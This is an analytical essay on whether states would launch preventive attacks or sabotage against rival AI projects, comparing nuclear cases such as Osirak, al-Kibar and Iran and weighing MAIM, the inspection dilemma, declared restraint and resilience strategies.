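Israel bombed al-Kibar apparently without knowing where Syria kept the fuel, and the coalition's first target list in 1991 missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. The attackers went ahead despite these gaps partly because they thought waiting would be worse. AI could put governments under more pressure to act early, because a rival might make decisive progress while they were still collecting evidence.

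Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect states to be more cautious about attacking AI projects. President George W. Bush would not bomb Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, when his agencies had low confidence that it had a weapons program. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the question more systematically in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, would tempt states to go to war. They develop a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms,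 but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

This conclusion fits the nuclear record better than MAIM, in which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states that are behind to sabotage the leader. Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons when they bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran to stop them from catching up. If AI follows the same pattern, the greatest danger might come after one state has pulled ahead, when it has both a lead to protect and better means of attack.

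The low probability estimate depends on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI points out that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. It does not conclude that anyone should keep them uninformed. A government that learned the facts late, during a crisis, might react worse.

Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

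In 1962 the United States had aerial photographs of the missiles in Cuba, and even then President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. A government facing a suspected AI project would probably have weaker evidence and no agreed sign that the danger had arrived. That makes an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centers less likely than the strikes on Syria or Iran were. Weak evidence is less of an obstacle to covert sabotage, which carries less risk and needs less proof.

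### Would an attack close off access?

Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites since June 2025, but no comparable inspectors monitor AI projects. Rivals learn about each other's AI mostly from what companies publish, the models they release and the people they hire. A government could restrict much of that by decree after an attack, so a rival might lose its sources of information faster than the IAEA lost access in Iran.

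Milder attacks could have the same effect. After the suspected sabotage at Natanz in 2020, Iran planned to rebuild the wrecked workshop inside a mountain. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are espionage and sabotage like this. If the victim reacts as Iran did, an attacker might delay the project by a few months but lose the ability to monitor it.

On the other hand, companies that sell AI need to stay fairly open. AWS described the damage to its Gulf facilities on a public dashboard because customers had to know which services were down. Companies also compete for researchers and investors by showing what their models can do. Complete secrecy would therefore hurt an AI power much more than barring inspectors hurt Iran. Governments would be more likely to close off only the few most advanced projects, which are the ones a rival would most want to see.

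### The inspection dilemma

States could try to avoid these dangers by agreeing to inspections, but this often fails. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse because inspections can also reveal how to attack them. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state could in principle remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

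An agreement must therefore let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no agreement is possible.

Their model shows how the first requirement depends on speed. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *t* the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful one. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if caught without it. Leaving out discounting and the cost of the effort, a state has no reason to cheat if

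[λ + *t*(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, because the opponent withdraws its concessions when it detects the effort or the weapon appears. Suppose G is three times S. Then *t* must be at least 2λ / (1 − λ). If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success per period, detection must work about 22 percent of the time. At a 30 percent chance of success, that rises to about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why rapid progress in AI would require much closer monitoring than a slow nuclear program.

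Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which had the job of concealing weapons programs. It also protected Saddam, and the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like the palaces and the Special Security Office, and many American officials took this as proof that it was hiding weapons.

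This account explains the standoffs over the palaces well, but it is less helpful for 1991, when Iraq lied about programs that existed. Coe and Vaynman think that without the dilemma, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is doubtful if, as Kaufmann argues, senior American officials had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001.

Their other cases are closer to AI. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit military aircraft, partly because nobody could tell where civilian production ended and military production began. Large data centers resemble the warships in this respect, but the work inside them is more like aircraft production. On this reasoning, states could probably agree more easily on the size of data centers than on their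 use.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how better-designed inspections can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself, and the two sides eventually agreed on more limited ones. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for AI verifiers that would do something similar.

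### Asking for openness while threatening sabotage

MAIM makes the inspection dilemma worse. It calls for states to admit inspectors, leave their AI projects unhardened and accept that rivals may sabotage them. An inspector who checks a data center's power supply, cooling and network connections learns what a saboteur would need to know. Because the site is unhardened, this knowledge is more useful to an attacker, so the state can safely allow less access. But rivals need more access because AI progresses quickly.

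Supporters of MAIM can reasonably reply that satellites already show where large data centers are, so inspections would add little to a missile target list. They can add that both sides would be vulnerable, which might discourage either from exploiting what it learned. But this reply is weaker for cyberattacks and theft than for missiles, because an inspector inside the building could learn about weaknesses that satellites can't see.

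Inspections would also burden some states more than others. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be less risky for a state where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That would make inspections easier for the United States to accept than for China, although American companies also have valuable secrets to protect.

States that threaten sabotage could ease the problem by promising not to attack data centers that a rival had declared and opened to inspectors. Openness would then bring some protection, and only hidden or forbidden work would face the threat of sabotage. Such a promise would be hard to believe, since Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant that inspectors had visited.

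Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state was complying, which could work if both sides trusted it. The IAEA was supposed to play that role in Iran, but its reports to member governments were detailed enough to help an attacker. An AI inspectorate would need stricter limits on what it could share. It might report "no violation found" without saying how many chips a data center had or how they were arranged.

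### Protection, restraint or resilience

States that reject this bargain may protect their projects better. *Against racing to AGI* warns that rivals might then have only missiles left to threaten them with. Iran's history gives this warning some support. Its enemies used a computer worm and probably explosives before they used bombers, and the milder methods only delayed its enrichment program. But bombing a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous, so its rivals might conclude that they had no usable threat.

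Another approach is to make rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States could send costly signals, such as public commitments that would damage its reputation if it broke them. It could also offer what the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make such threats difficult or impossible to carry out.

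A state that gained overwhelming power might break its earlier promises, either because it no longer cared about its reputation or because a later government did not share the intentions of the one that made them. Libya shows that a bargain can be worth little after a few years. NATO helped overthrow Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his weapons programs.

Private ownership of AI companies might not reassure rivals either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. Still, they argue that restraint need not be fully convincing. A rival may doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Small assurances could be enough to keep such a rival from attacking.

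RAND's *AGI Rideout* strategy relies less on promises. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race in which each government believes the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would have the United States rely on resilience and countermeasures, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win. They take the idea from the measures that stabilized the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

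The nuclear cases support part of this strategy. Attackers had good reason to strike Osirak and al-Kibar, where one raid could destroy the only reactor. If American AI work could continue after the loss of several data centers, a rival would gain less by attacking them. The strategy also doesn't require intrusive inspections or a precise line between safe and dangerous AI.

The main weakness of resilience is that it provides no way to stop a dangerous project. If the danger is that someone loses control of a superintelligence, spare data centers offer little protection. Resilience can also look threatening. Iran called Fordow a protected backup, but other governments suspected it was a bomb plant, and a rival might be just as suspicious of buried American data centers.

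Spare capacity and backups in known locations would make AI work more resilient without hiding how much computing a country had. Concealed sites would protect it better from attack, but would also make rivals less certain about what they faced. Backups were enough for most AWS customers in the Gulf, although data stored only in the ruined UAE zone is gone.
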